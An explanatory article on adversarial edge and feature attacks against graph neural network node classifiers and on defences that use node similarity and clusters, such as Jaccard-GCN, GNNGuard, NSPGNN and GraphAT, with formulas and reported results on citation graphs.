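# Using similar nodes and clusters to defend graph neural networks against adversarial perturbations

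## What does an attack on a node classifier change?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for connected items, such as papers that cite one another, people who are friends, or accounts that send each other money. It computes a representation of each item, or node, from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including recommendation, drug discovery, fraud detection and power grids.

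Relying on neighbours makes a GNN accurate, but it also makes it vulnerable to attack. An attacker who can add or remove a few connections can change the prediction for a node, sometimes without touching the node itself. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) describes a fraudster who hijacks some accounts and alters them so that a classifier mislabels another account that he does not control. The paper started this line of research, and defences followed quickly. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) categorises 49 of them. One family of defences judges a node partly by other nodes that resemble it, or by the cluster it belongs to. Why that might help depends on how the classifier works and what the attacker can change.

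### Classifying papers by their citations

Node classification means predicting a class for every node of a graph when only some nodes have labels. Cora, for example, is a graph of 2,708 research papers in seven topics, with an edge between two papers when one cites the other. Each paper has a feature vector with 1,433 entries that record which words it contains. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their model on the topics of 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and had it predict the rest. The words and citations of every paper are available during training, but only those 140 labels are.

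The citations make classification much more accurate. In *Rethinking Independent Cross-Entropy Loss For Graph-Structured Data*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a plain neural network on the words alone, and it classified 58.65% of Cora's test papers correctly. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), which also uses the citations, reached 81.70%. The gain comes from homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. For example, a paper on neural networks mostly cites other papers on neural networks. Some graphs instead show heterophily, meaning that linked nodes mostly belong to different classes.

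The GCN is still the usual undefended baseline. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\, H^{(l)}\, W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and $\tilde A = A + I$ adds an edge from every node to itself. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of edges, including the one to itself. The rows of $H^{(l)}$ are the nodes' representations after $l$ layers, starting from the feature vectors, $H^{(0)} = X$. Training adjusts the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero.

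In plain words, each node takes a weighted mean of its own representation and its neighbours', and the layer then multiplies the result by a weight matrix that all nodes share. The link between nodes $i$ and $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, where $\tilde d$ is the number of links, so a neighbour with few links of its own counts for more than a hub does. (These weights do not add up to exactly one, but "mean" is close enough for what follows.) Kipf and Welling stack two such layers and end with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities:

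$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A \tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

After two rounds of averaging, a node's prediction depends on everything within two steps of it, so an edge can change a paper's predicted topic even if it does not touch that paper.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal Y_L$ of labelled nodes,

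$$\mathcal L = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal Y_L} \sum_{c} Y_{ic} \ln Z_{ic},$$

where $Y_{ic}$ is 1 if $c$ is node $i$'s true class and 0 otherwise. Each labelled node thus contributes the negative log of the probability that the model gives its true class: about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Dividing by the number of labelled nodes gives the average, with its minimum in the same place.

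Miao and colleagues point out that adding up the nodes' losses in this way assumes the labels are independent once the representations are known. Maximum likelihood calls for the weights that maximise the joint probability of the training labels, $p(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid z_1,\dots,z_L)$, where $z_i$ is the representation of node $i$. Cross-entropy replaces this joint probability with the product $\prod_i p(y_i \mid z_i)$, whose logarithm is a sum. The replacement is exact only if the labels are independent in this sense, and there is little reason to expect that in a homophilic graph, where a paper's topic is evidence about the topics of neighbouring papers. A GCN does mix the neighbours' features into $z_i$, but no term of the loss relates a node's label to its neighbours' labels. Miao and colleagues argue that this makes the model overconfident on its few training nodes, and that attackers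 exploit this overconfidence.

### A vote among neighbours

The weakness of averaging shows up in a model much smaller than a GCN. Give every node a single score, with positive scores meaning one class and negative scores the other, and let the prediction be the sign of the plain mean over a node and its neighbours. Suppose a node and its two neighbours all have score +1, so that the mean is 1. An attacker now links the node to $k$ nodes with score −1. The mean becomes

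$$\frac{3-k}{3+k},$$

which is 0.5 for one false neighbour, 0.2 for two and 0 for three. At four it turns negative, about −0.14, and the prediction flips. The node's own score is still +1 and so are those of its two real neighbours.

For a node with $d$ neighbours on its side, the same sum gives $(d+1-k)/(d+1+k)$, which turns negative at $k = d+2$. Cutting off a real neighbour lowers the numerator by one, as adding a false neighbour does. But the attacker soon runs out of real neighbours to cut, while the supply of false ones is almost unlimited.

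Well-connected nodes should therefore take more changes to attack, and they do. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on undefended models, with a limit of one to five edge changes. The attacks caused the models to misclassify only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the highest degree (number of neighbours). Zügner and colleagues had instead allowed their attacker a number of changes equal to the target's degree plus two, which is also the number that flips the plain mean. Under that rule, the share of nodes with more than 100 links that the model classified correctly fell from 100% to 5%, so a high degree does little beyond increasing the number of changes an attacker needs.

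Real nodes also tend to be misclassified after fewer changes than the toy node, because their neighbours seldom agree so completely. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, changing a single edge misled a GCN on 26% to 33% of the Cora targets, depending on which optimised attack chose the edge and whether the model was trained before or after the change. The GCN had classified all of these targets correctly on the clean graph. This range does not apply to Cora as a whole, because the 50 targets in each run included ten chosen because the model was barely right about them and ten chosen because they had the fewest links.

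### The attacker's problem

Formally, an attacker replaces the adjacency matrix $A$ with an altered one, $\tilde A$ (from here on the tilde marks the attacker's graph and no longer the added self-links), and looks for the alteration that does the most harm within a budget of $\Delta$ edge changes:

$$\max_{\tilde A}\; \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta}(\tilde A, X),\, y\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tilde A - A \rVert_0 \le 2\Delta.$$

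$f_\theta$ is the classifier with weights $\theta$, and $y$ holds the true classes. $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts the entries where the two matrices differ, and the 2 is there because every undirected edge fills two entries. The attack loss measures how wrong the predictions are. A common choice is based on the classification margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The model misclassifies a node when this margin is negative.

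Trying every combination of edge changes is infeasible. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes that the attacker could link or unlink, so even two changes allow about 6.7 trillion combinations. Gradient descent, the usual optimization method in machine learning, does not apply directly because it makes small adjustments, and an edge can only be present or absent.

In an *evasion* attack the model has finished training on the clean graph, $\theta$ stays fixed, and the formula above is the whole problem. In a *poisoning* attack the perturbation comes first and the model then trains on the altered graph. The weights now depend on the attacker's choice, which gives the problem two levels:

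$$\max_{\tilde A}\; \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X),\, y\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta}(\tilde A, X),\, y\right),$$

under the same budget. The inner minimisation is an entire training run, so in principle the attacker has to retrain the model for every candidate graph.

Mujkanovic and colleagues accordingly call evasion the easier setting for an attacker. Yet poisoning can do more damage once the attacker has found which edges to change. In the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, the attack Nettack, changing one edge, misled undefended models on 27.8% of targets in evasion and 32.5% in poisoning, averaged over three homophilic graphs and four models. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) suggests a reason. Zügner and Günnemann trained one set of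 weights on a clean citation graph and another on a copy in which their attack had modified a quarter of the edges, then tested each set on the other graph. The clean weights were 85% accurate on the clean graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one, while the poisoned weights were only 52% accurate on the clean graph. Evasion changes only the model's input at prediction time, whereas most of the harm from this poisoning attack came through the weights learned in training.

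Attacks also differ in what they change. A *structural* attack adds or deletes edges, and a *feature* attack alters the nodes' features, for instance by inserting words into a paper's abstract. Zügner and colleagues allowed both under one budget and found that edge changes affected the model more than feature changes did, and that combining the two had the strongest effect. Results on the "robustness" of defences in this field are nearly always about edge changes. Only one of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues examined came with any discussion of feature perturbations.

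Attacks also differ in their target. Some aim at one node, and researchers often tie the budget to that node's degree. Others aim to lower accuracy on the whole test set, with a budget that is a percentage of the graph's edges. An attacker can target a single node directly, by changing its links, or indirectly, through nearby nodes. On the citation graph Cora-ML, direct attacks by Zügner and colleagues cut the share of correctly classified targets from 90% to 1%, while the weaker indirect attacks, through five of the target's neighbours, cut it to 67%.

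The attacker's knowledge matters most for judging a defence. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the labels, a black-box attacker has neither, and a grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, reports that grey-box attackers usually train a surrogate model on the same data and attack that. This produces a *transfer* attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation against another model, usually an undefended GCN, and then applies it to the defence. An *adaptive* attack uses full knowledge of the defence to try to break it.

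Any attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, and a weak attack gives a bound that is too high. A defence that survives a transfer attack has withstood edges chosen to attack a different model. Mujkanovic and colleagues make this point most strongly, but they grant that transfer attacks are useful in security work, since a real adversary is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data.

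### How Nettack, Metattack and PGD choose edges

Nettack, introduced by Zügner and colleagues, targets one node at a time. It trains a surrogate GCN without the non-linear function between the layers, so the scores reduce to $\hat A^2 X W$. It then computes exactly how far adding or removing each candidate edge would push the target towards a wrong class, makes the most harmful change, and repeats until the budget runs out. Two rules keep the changes inconspicuous. The graph's degree distribution must stay almost the same, and any word added to a paper must plausibly occur with the words already there. The search is slow on large graphs.

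Metattack, developed by Zügner and Günnemann, poisons a whole graph. It treats the adjacency matrix as a training setting, like the learning rate. The algorithm trains a surrogate for 100 steps, then differentiates the attack loss back through all of them to estimate how adding or removing the edge between each pair of nodes would change the trained model. It makes the change with the highest estimate and starts over. The attacker does not know the test labels, so the strongest version uses the surrogate's predictions instead. With 5% of the edges changed, the error of a GCN rose from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 6.4% to 22.5% on Polblogs, a graph of political blogs. On CiteSeer, another citation graph, the GCN did worse than a classifier that ignored the links.

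On Cora-ML, 71.4% of Metattack's changes inserted an edge between nodes of different classes. This does not explain all of the attack's strength, because the choice of specific edges also matters a good deal. A simpler attack that picked edges at random, always deleting within a class and inserting between classes, raised the error only to 18.0%, even though it used all the true labels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adjusts all pairs of nodes together instead of flipping them one at a time. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives every pair a number between 0 and 1, the degree to which the attack flips that pair. Since these numbers can change in small steps, ordinary gradient descent works on them. If the numbers add up to more than the budget after a step, the projection subtracts the same amount from all of them and clips the results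 to the range from 0 to 1, with the amount chosen so that the clipped total fits the budget. At the end, the algorithm uses the numbers as probabilities to draw several random sets of whole edges to flip, and keeps the most damaging set that respects the budget.

PGD can optimize all its changes together, whereas greedy methods like Nettack and Metattack can't revise their early choices and, according to Mujkanovic and colleagues, tend to be weaker as a result. However, PGD loses some effectiveness when its fractional changes are converted back to whole edges. It also needs a lot of memory because it considers every pair of nodes, and even PubMed, a medium-sized citation graph, has 194 million pairs.

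### The usual test graphs

Much of the evidence comes from four graphs. Kipf and Welling give the sizes of the first three. Zügner and Günnemann give the size of the fourth, Polblogs, a graph of blogs from around the 2004 American election. The last column is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
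| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 4.0 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | 2.8 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | none | 2 | 27.4 |

All four graphs are homophilic. The three citation graphs are also sparse, which makes them easy to attack. A typical paper in CiteSeer has about three links, so a handful of false links will outnumber the real ones in the vote. Polblogs is much denser, but its nodes have no features of their own for a defence to compare.

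Comparing results from different papers requires checking which graph each one used. Cora-ML, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, is a different graph from Cora. Attack papers often keep only the largest connected part of a graph, which shrinks CiteSeer to 2,110 nodes. Edge counts also vary with how the data was cleaned, and Ngo and colleagues count 5,069 edges in Cora. A budget of 5% of edges therefore means 253 changes on Cora by their count, 271 by another, and 399 on Cora-ML.

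Much of what researchers know about attacks and defences also comes from small graphs of a few thousand nodes. When Ngo and colleagues used a citation graph of 169,343 nodes, they could complete only three of their seven attacks within a 120-hour limit.

### What the false edges leave alone

In the example of the node with two real neighbours and four false ones, the attack turns the node's mean negative but leaves most of the evidence about its class unchanged. If the node is a paper, its words are the same as before, and so are the other papers that use similar words, whether or not a citation connects them. The two real neighbours are still among papers on the same topic. If the node belongs to a cluster of 30 papers, all with score +1, the cluster's mean would stay positive even if the four false neighbours were added to it, dropping only to 26/34, or about 0.76.

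Defences that use similar nodes and clusters rely on signals that the attack may have left intact. Miao and colleagues write that the signal from a node's cluster "may be free from spiteful interference". An attacker who also wants to corrupt that signal has to use more of the perturbation budget, or choose edges that corrupt both the neighbourhood and the cluster.

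## How do defences find and discount edges between dissimilar nodes?

False edges in an attacked graph are not marked, so to discount them, a defender needs a property that they have and genuine edges mostly lack. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed that false edges join nodes that have little in common, a property that many later filters rely on.

### False neighbours share few words

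Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on a citation graph and selected the papers it classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.8. They then attacked these papers with FGSM, a simple method that uses the gradient of the loss to choose changes, and compared the words of linked papers before and after. The attack sharply increased the number of neighbours that shared few words with the target.

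Nettack made the same kind of choice. One of the papers, node 200, had three links. Nettack removed node 200's link to a paper with a word similarity of 0.113 and linked it to two papers that shared no words with it. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, but 0.113 counts as similar in this graph. Nettack could also have changed words, but it changed none.

Both attacks choose changes only by how much they raise the loss, and adding dissimilar neighbours raises it most. An added neighbour shifts every entry of the target's averaged features, while changing a word shifts only one, which the other neighbours can easily mask. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) lists this pattern as "generally accepted", along with the observation that attackers add more edges than they delete. But the tendency to connect dissimilar nodes is specific to particular attacks, and Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that defenders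 often derive their filters from the edges of a single attack.

A filter of this kind also trusts the features. How far an attacker could corrupt them is the subject of Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*. They removed the non-linear functions from a GCN and solved for the feature change $\Delta X$ that moves its output most, given a limit $\gamma$ on the sum of the squared changes:

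$$\Delta X^{*} = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\lVert \tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\rVert}\; w_1^{\top}.$$

Here $\tilde D$ holds each node's number of links, including the one to itself, $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and $w_1$ is the direction in feature space that the model's combined weights amplify most. The best attack shifts every node's features in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the square root of the node's number of links. The "separation" in the title refers to the fact that the amounts depend only on the graph and the direction only on the weights.

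The theorem has no bearing on what Wu and colleagues saw, because it does not cover edges, which Mafi and colleagues leave to future work. The experiments by Mafi and colleagues show that features are a fairly safe guide when the attacker can edit only a few nodes, but a poor one when the attacker can edit them all. Changing five words of a Cora paper, using a version of the attack built for single targets, misled a GCN on 23.0% of 40 targets. That is a smaller share than a single well-chosen edge misled in the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, although the targets differed. A larger change spread over all the nodes cut accuracy on Cora from 82.7% to 16.0%.

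### Jaccard-GCN deletes edges before training

The defence that Wu and colleagues built on their observation is now usually called Jaccard-GCN. It measures the similarity of two papers by the Jaccard index, the number of words that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one:

$$J_{uv} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}.$$

$M_{11}$ counts the words that papers $u$ and $v$ share, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ count the words that only one of them has. The formula ignores words that both papers lack. A Cora paper contains only a few of the 1,433 words in the vocabulary, so any two papers both lack nearly all of the words, and counting these would make them look similar.

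For example, a paper with the word set {1, 2, 3, 4} might cite one with the set {3, 4, 5, 6}. They share two of the six words that appear in either paper, so their similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. The first paper might also be linked to one with the set {7, 8}. They share no words, so their similarity is 0. If the formula counted words missing from both papers as agreement, this second pair would agree on 1,427 of 1,433 entries and look almost identical.

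The defence has three steps:

1. Compute $J_{uv}$ for every edge in the graph.
2. Delete every edge whose similarity is at or below a threshold $\epsilon$. Wu and colleagues used 0, so the link to {7, 8} goes and the link to {3, 4, 5, 6} stays.
3. Train an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph.

The method adds no parameters to the model and needs only one pass over the edges. Wu and colleagues tested it only on the two citation graphs, where it lengthened training by 7.5 and 3.8 seconds. It cannot restore genuine edges that an attacker has deleted, so node 200 would lose its two false neighbours but not regain its real one. It also needs features that nodes can share. Wu and colleagues gave each blog in Polblogs a feature of its own so that a GCN could run on the graph, but the filter would then delete every edge because no two blogs have a feature in common.

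Before arriving at this rule, they let the GCN learn a weight for each edge during training. Nettack had caused the model to misclassify one paper with a confidence of 0.998. With learned weights, the model classified it correctly with a confidence of 0.912, and most of the edges with low similarity had received low weights. All of that paper's genuine neighbours shared at least one word with it, so the attacker had added every edge with zero similarity. Deleting such edges before training would probably give much the same benefit without the extra parameters.

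To test the filter, Wu and colleagues attacked 40 nodes per graph: the ten with the highest prediction scores, the ten with the lowest, and twenty chosen at random. They retrained the model after each attack, so this was a poisoning test. Against Nettack, the filter raised the share of targets that the GCN classified correctly from 2.5% to 60.0% on the first graph and from 2.5% to 77.5% on CiteSeer. Against the three other attacks, the defended model classified between 62.5% and 82.5% of targets correctly, and the undefended model never more than 5%.

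These numbers are hard to compare with others. Wu and colleagues do not state the attack budget, and they call the first graph Cora-ML but list the size of Cora (2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges).

### GNNGuard reweights edges in every layer

Jaccard-GCN uses the raw features once to either keep each edge at full strength or remove it. *GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) instead gives each edge a graded weight, which it recomputes in each layer of the network. It works inside any GNN that passes messages between neighbours.

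In each layer, GNNGuard first computes the cosine similarity between the current representations $h_u$ and $h_v$ of every linked pair:

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\lVert h_u\rVert\,\lVert h_v\rVert}.$$

In the first layer, the defence compares the nodes' raw features. In the second, it compares the representations the network has computed from those features, so an edge that looked harmless in the first layer can look suspicious in the second.

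Next, it turns the similarities into weights. If $N_u$ is the number of neighbours whose similarity to $u$ is not zero, then

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}}\cdot\frac{N_u}{N_u+1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{N_u+1},$$

where the sum runs over $u$'s neighbours. The node keeps the share it would have in a plain mean, and the neighbours divide the rest in proportion to their similarity.

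GNNGuard's third step is to prune edges. Each edge has two weights, $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$, because each node divides the edge's similarity by its total similarity to its own neighbours. The same edge can therefore have a small weight for a paper with many links and a large weight for a paper with two citations. A small learned function maps the two weights to a number between 0 and 1, and GNNGuard sets the edge's weight to zero if that number is below 0.5.

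Finally, the method mixes the result, $\hat\alpha_{uv}$, with the weight from the layer before:

$$\omega^{(k)}_{uv} = \beta\,\omega^{(k-1)}_{uv} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha^{(k)}_{uv}.$$

The network learns $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. Zhang and Zitnik call this the layer-wise graph memory. It prevents abrupt changes to the graph between layers, which can destabilise training. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, an edge with weight 0.2 in the first layer still has weight 0.1 in the second, even if GNNGuard prunes it there.

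In the small example, a node with score +1 has two real neighbours with score +1 and four false ones with score −1, so the plain mean is −0.14. The weights could make this mean positive without any pruning. Suppose the real neighbours have similarity 0.4 to the node and the false ones 0.05. The similarities add up to 1 and $N_u$ is 6, so each real neighbour gets a weight of 0.34, each false one 0.04, and the node itself 0.14. The weighted mean is then about +0.66. Jaccard-GCN would raise the mean to 1 if the false neighbours shared no words with the node, but would leave it at −0.14 if each of them shared a single word.

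Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard against poisoning attacks with five GNNs and four graphs. In the direct Nettack attack, the budget was roughly equal to the target's number of neighbours. In the indirect Nettack attack, the attacker altered the links of five of the target's neighbours, with a similar budget for each. Metattack could change 20% of all edges. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a GCN on Cora, CiteSeer and a 31,971-node part of ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation graph.

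| Attack | Graph | No defence | Jaccard-GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, direct | Cora | 25.0 | 52.5 | 70.5 |
| Nettack, direct | CiteSeer | 17.5 | 43.5 | 72.0 |
| Nettack, direct | ogbn-arxiv | 23.5 | 30.5 | 42.5 |
| Nettack, indirect | Cora | 41.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 |
| Nettack, indirect | CiteSeer | 43.5 | 67.5 | 74.5 |
| Nettack, indirect | ogbn-arxiv | 54.5 | 61.5 | 72.5 |
| Metattack, 20% | Cora | 57.8 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
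| Metattack, 20% | CiteSeer | 60.1 | 64.6 | 68.1 |
| Metattack, 20% | ogbn-arxiv | 41.0 | 40.9 | 44.4 |

Against direct Nettack attacks, GNNGuard beat the best of three rival defences by an average of 15.3 percentage points across twenty combinations of model and graph. Its lead under Metattack was much smaller. In these tests, Jaccard-GCN scored 43.5% on CiteSeer under Nettack, compared with 77.5% in its own paper. The attack budget is missing from that earlier paper, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from a stronger attack.

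On Cora, GNNGuard kept about 70% of Nettack's 40 targets correctly classified, which is far better than 25% but below the starting point of 100%, since the model had classified every target correctly before the attack. Zhang and Zitnik write that GNNGuard restores accuracy to about the level without an attack, which for a GCN on Cora is 82.6%. That figure is the accuracy over the whole test set, so it is the wrong comparison for the Nettack results. This difference also explains how some models in the paper could score higher under attack than on the clean graph.

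The benefit also depends on how much the attacker changes. When Metattack altered 5% of Cora's edges, GNNGuard raised the GCN's accuracy by only half a point, from 77.1% to 77.6%. When it altered 25% of them, the gain was 19.8 points.

Pruning improves the results more than the memory does. On ogbn-arxiv under direct Nettack attacks, the full method reached 42.5%, compared with 40.5% without the memory and 35.0% without pruning.

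Researchers still use both ideas as baselines. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) tests similarity pruning and GNNGuard against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker attaches a small subgraph that triggers a chosen prediction. However, the original papers reported gains only against attacks designed without considering the filter. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that both defences lose much of their advantage against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind.

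### NSPGNN compares whole neighbourhoods

Comparing two nodes' own features works only if genuine neighbours resemble each other, which they often do not in a heterophilic graph. Zhang and Zitnik avoided this problem on one synthetic graph by comparing the pattern of links around each node, such as the number of triangles it belongs to. Zhu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity*, compare the features of the nodes' neighbours, since two nodes with different features can still have very similar neighbours.

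Their argument starts from a GCN without non-linear functions, whose scores are $\hat A^{\tau} X W$ after $\tau$ rounds of averaging. The rows of $A^{\tau}X$ are the nodes' aggregated features, and the matrix

$$K = (A^{\tau}X)(A^{\tau}X)^{\top}$$

holds the similarity of each pair of rows. Zhu and colleagues follow one training step and derive that the attacker's loss changes in proportion to

$$-\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,\delta_i \delta_j^{\top},$$

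where $\delta_i$ is the error in node $i$'s predicted probabilities, scaled down by its degree. (They write the attack as a minimisation, so a lower attack loss is better for the attacker.) Since the similarity enters with a minus sign, they conclude that an attacker gains most by linking pairs for which $K_{ij}$ is low. Nothing in the derivation requires linked nodes to share a class, so they expect the rule to hold for homophilic and heterophilic graphs alike.

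That conclusion goes further than the formula supports. The derivation varies the model's weights and keeps the graph fixed, so it does not give the effect of adding an edge between $i$ and $j$. The sign of each term also depends on whether the two nodes' errors point in the same direction.

The measurements by Zhu and colleagues are more convincing. They attacked Chameleon, a graph in which only 23% of edges join nodes of the same class, with Metattack and with MinMax, an attack from Xu and colleagues that alternately updates the perturbation and the model's weights. The raw features of linked nodes were about equally similar for genuine and false edges, so a filter like Jaccard-GCN would be unable to tell the edges apart. After one or two rounds of aggregation, nodes joined by false edges were clearly less similar than those joined by genuine ones. After five or ten rounds the difference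 disappeared, because repeated averaging makes all nodes look alike. The same measure also separated false from genuine edges on the homophilic graphs Cora, CiteSeer and Photo.

NSPGNN, the resulting method, builds new graphs instead of cleaning the old one. It builds two "positive" graphs, one from $AX$ and one from $A^2X$, by linking every node to the $k$ nodes with the most similar aggregated features. It also builds two "negative" graphs that link every node to the least similar ones. Each layer then averages a node's representation with its neighbours' in the positive graphs and pushes it away from its neighbours' in the negative graphs. Learned weights balance the one-step and two-step versions. The original edges are used only to compute the aggregated features, but a false edge can still do harm by adding the wrong node's features to the sum.

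On Squirrel, another heterophilic graph, NSPGNN was 49.98% accurate after Metattack changed 25% of the edges, while the best of seven other methods reached 37.45%. When MinMax changed the same share of edges, the figures were 41.53% and 33.19%. Some of NSPGNN's lead on this graph comes from being a better classifier even without an attack. On the clean graph it led by 62.21% to 53.68%, a gap of 8.5 points, compared with 8.3 under MinMax. On Crocodile, a third heterophilic graph, NSPGNN came second when MinMax changed 25% of the edges, with 59.36% against 60.76%.

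Six of the seven baselines in these comparisons are models for heterophilic graphs, not defences. In a separate comparison, Zhu and colleagues report that NSPGNN did better than Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard on every graph they tried, including homophilic ones. Most of the benefit comes from the positive graphs, since removing the negative ones lowered accuracy on Squirrel under the heaviest Metattack by only 1.4 points.

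### What a filter costs on a clean graph

A defender usually does not know whether anyone has attacked the graph, so the filter also runs on clean data, where every edge it deletes is genuine. Two papers on the same topic can use different words, and the citation between them may be the best evidence that they are related. Deleting an edge does the most harm to papers with few links. A typical CiteSeer paper has about three, so deleting one removes about a third of its neighbours.

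Filtering with a threshold of zero barely changes accuracy on clean data. Wu and colleagues measured 80.9% without the filter and 80.7% with it on their first graph, and 69.5% and 69.6% on CiteSeer. These averages exclude runs with accuracy of 75% or lower on the first graph, or 65% or lower on CiteSeer, so they could hide occasional bad results. GNNGuard also had little effect on clean data. Over the twenty combinations of model and graph, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and in twelve of them accuracy rose slightly.

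Even a small loss of accuracy on clean graphs can outweigh the gain under attack if attacks are weak or rare. GNNGuard lowered a GCN's accuracy by 0.9 points on clean Cora and raised it by half a point when Metattack changed 5% of the edges.

Heavier pruning reduces accuracy more. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) removed 20% of CiteSeer's edges, chosen by a spectral score instead of feature similarity, and accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.2%. *EdgePruner* (2023), which prunes graphs for a training method that does not need labels, reports accuracy losses of up to about 3.5% on clean graphs.

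This limits how far a defender can raise the threshold of Jaccard-GCN. At a threshold of zero, the defence keeps a false edge if its two papers share even one word. A threshold of 0.12 would remove many such edges, but it would also have removed node 200's genuine link to the paper with similarity 0.113, the same link that Nettack removed.

Similarity is also only a proxy for whether an edge helps or harms classification. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) criticises similarity filters on these grounds. Its method scores each edge by how much it affects a theoretical bound on the model's error on new data, then removes the edges with the highest scores.

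## How can similarity between nodes be written into the training loss?

A defender can add a similarity term to the cross-entropy loss, with a coefficient that sets its weight. Training then optimizes the model, and in one design also the graph, for both terms at once, whereas a filter like Jaccard-GCN deletes edges by a rule that doesn't use the labels. Of four loss-based designs from 2019 to 2023, the earliest treats linked nodes as similar, while the later three rely on the nodes' features.

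### GraphAT penalises disagreement between neighbours

Adversarial training changes each training input slightly, in the direction that hurts the model most, and then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. In image recognition every input stands alone. In a graph, a change to one node's features spreads to its neighbours, so Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, measured the harm by how far a node's prediction departs from the predictions of its neighbours. Their method, GraphAT, minimises

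$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \beta\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i} d\big(f_\theta(x_i+r_i),\,f_\theta(x_j)\big),$$

where the perturbation $r_i$ is the small feature change that does the most harm under the current weights:

$$r_i = \arg\max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i} d\big(f_\theta(x_i+r),\,f_\theta(x_j)\big).$$

Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the predicted class distribution of node $i$ (a GCN also uses the rest of the graph to compute it), $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, and $d$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Feng and colleagues suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The cross-entropy $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ penalises wrong predictions on the labelled nodes, and the term with $\lambda$ penalises large weights, a standard way to limit overfitting. The last term penalises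 predictions that differ from the neighbours' under the worst small change to a node's features. It covers every node, so unlabelled nodes also contribute to training.

Suppose a node's prediction over two classes is (0.9, 0.1) and its neighbour's is (0.8, 0.2), so the divergence between them is about 0.04. If a small feature change moves the node's prediction to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence rises to 0.10, and training adjusts the weights so that the same change moves the prediction less.

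Finding the worst change exactly would take a lot of computation, so GraphAT approximates it by moving the node's features a distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient of the disagreement with respect to those features. This needs only one backward pass through the network. GraphAT also samples one to three neighbours per node instead of using them all.

GraphAT makes the GCN more accurate even without an attack. With Kipf and Welling's split, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.4% on CiteSeer and from 81.4% to 82.5% on Cora. Adding a fourth term, which keeps each node's prediction close to its own label or unperturbed prediction, raised accuracy by only another 0.3 points on CiteSeer and 0.1 on Cora.

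The evidence on attacks is limited. Feng and colleagues ran one robustness test, in which they perturbed the features in the same way as during training, with $\epsilon = 0.01$. On CiteSeer, the GCN lost 21.1% of its accuracy and GraphAT lost 4.1%, leaving roughly 55% and 70% of papers classified correctly. On Cora, the losses were 6.6% and 1.6%. A model should do well against the perturbations it trained on, so this test shows little more than that the training worked as intended.

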